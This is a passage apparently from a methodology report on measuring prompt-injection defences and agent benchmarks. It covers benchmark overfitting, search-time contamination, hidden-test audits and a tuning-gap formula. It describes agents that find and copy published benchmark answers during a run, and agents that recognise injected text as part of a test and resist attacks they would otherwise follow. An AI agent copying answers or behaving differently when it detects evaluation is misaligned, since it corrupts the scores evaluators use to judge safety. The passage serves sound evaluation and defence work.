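Developers can do too well on a public test without cheating, because repeatedly looking at its failures and fixing them gradually specialises the system for those tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that STeP, then a leading agent on WebArena, relied on instructions written for that benchmark's particular tasks, including one on how to build the address of a forum user's profile. Such instructions are legitimate engineering for that forum, but the resulting score is little evidence of how the agent would do on other websites.

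The same can happen to a defence. Its developers might add a rule for each published injection that gets through, or train a detector on the released text. The ASR on the public test would then fall much more than the risk to users.

Agents with web access can also find benchmark material during a run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this into three levels. At the lowest level, search results contain links that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the middle level, the agent finds material about the question that narrows its search. At the highest level, it finds the question with its correct answer and only has to copy it.

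Even a small amount of copying can affect a comparison. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of tasks by itself, but finds the published answers to a random 5% of them. Its score rises to 62%. A defence that restricts the agent to approved sites would prevent the copying and so appear to reduce utility by two points. Attack tests could also be distorted, because an agent that finds a description of the benchmark may recognise the injected text as part of a test and resist an attack that it would have followed elsewhere.

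Dong and colleagues recommend different precautions for different environments. On self-hosted sites, testers can block outside searches and allow only approved addresses. On the live web, looking things up is part of the task, so they suggest putting dates on tasks and answers. Company systems add the risk that the answers may be in the internal documents the agent searches. In all these settings, testers should log every address the agent opened and search the log for the benchmark's name and files. They can then report the score with and without the affected runs.

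### Why a hidden test needs its own audit

Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. Dong and colleagues could audit recorded failures without running any agents, because other researchers had published the trajectories. Chen found the mismatched vulnerabilities by reading public files. In a hidden test, the same faults could affect the ranking for years.

The organiser should therefore give independent auditors full access. They would check that the tasks are solvable, that the attacks fit the threat model, and that the scorer is right about a sample of both successes and failures. They would need to repeat the audit when the sites or the scorer change. The organiser could also retire a random share of the cases each year and publish them with their trajectories. Anyone could then check those cases for errors, and their error rate would be a fair estimate of the rate in the rest.

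A hidden set can help detect tuning if its mix of attacks matches the public set's. Let $P$ be the ASR on the public set and $H$ the ASR on the hidden one, with subscript $d$ for the defended agent and 0 for the undefended agent. The tuning gap is

$$(H_d - P_d) - (H_0 - P_0).$$

If the defended agent's ASR is 3% on the public set and 15% on the hidden set, the difference is 12 points. If the undefended agent's ASR also rises, from 30% to 32%, the hidden attacks are slightly stronger in general, and subtracting those 2 points leaves a gap of 10. With 100 cases in each set, the standard error of this gap could be almost 8 points, so a convincing result would need several hundred cases.

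### Results that only a company can produce

Some useful measurements, such as Anthropic's comparison of its models with and without its own safeguards, are possible only inside a company. Companies can also test a model before release and test with attacks they have seen others use against their customers.

Such results are most informative about changes within one test, such as the effect of a new safeguard on the same model. They can't show that the company's defence is better than a rival's, because the rival's defence hasn't faced the same attacks. The company also chooses which results to publish and may leave out disappointing ones.

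Companies could make these results more useful without releasing the sensitive text. They could state the number of cases, the attempt budget and the success rule, and let an outside evaluator choose runs at random and check the scoring. They could also run a public benchmark with the same model, harness and safeguards, which would give other researchers a result they can try to reproduce. Some tests don't need to be private. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did their work at Amazon and published their attacks.
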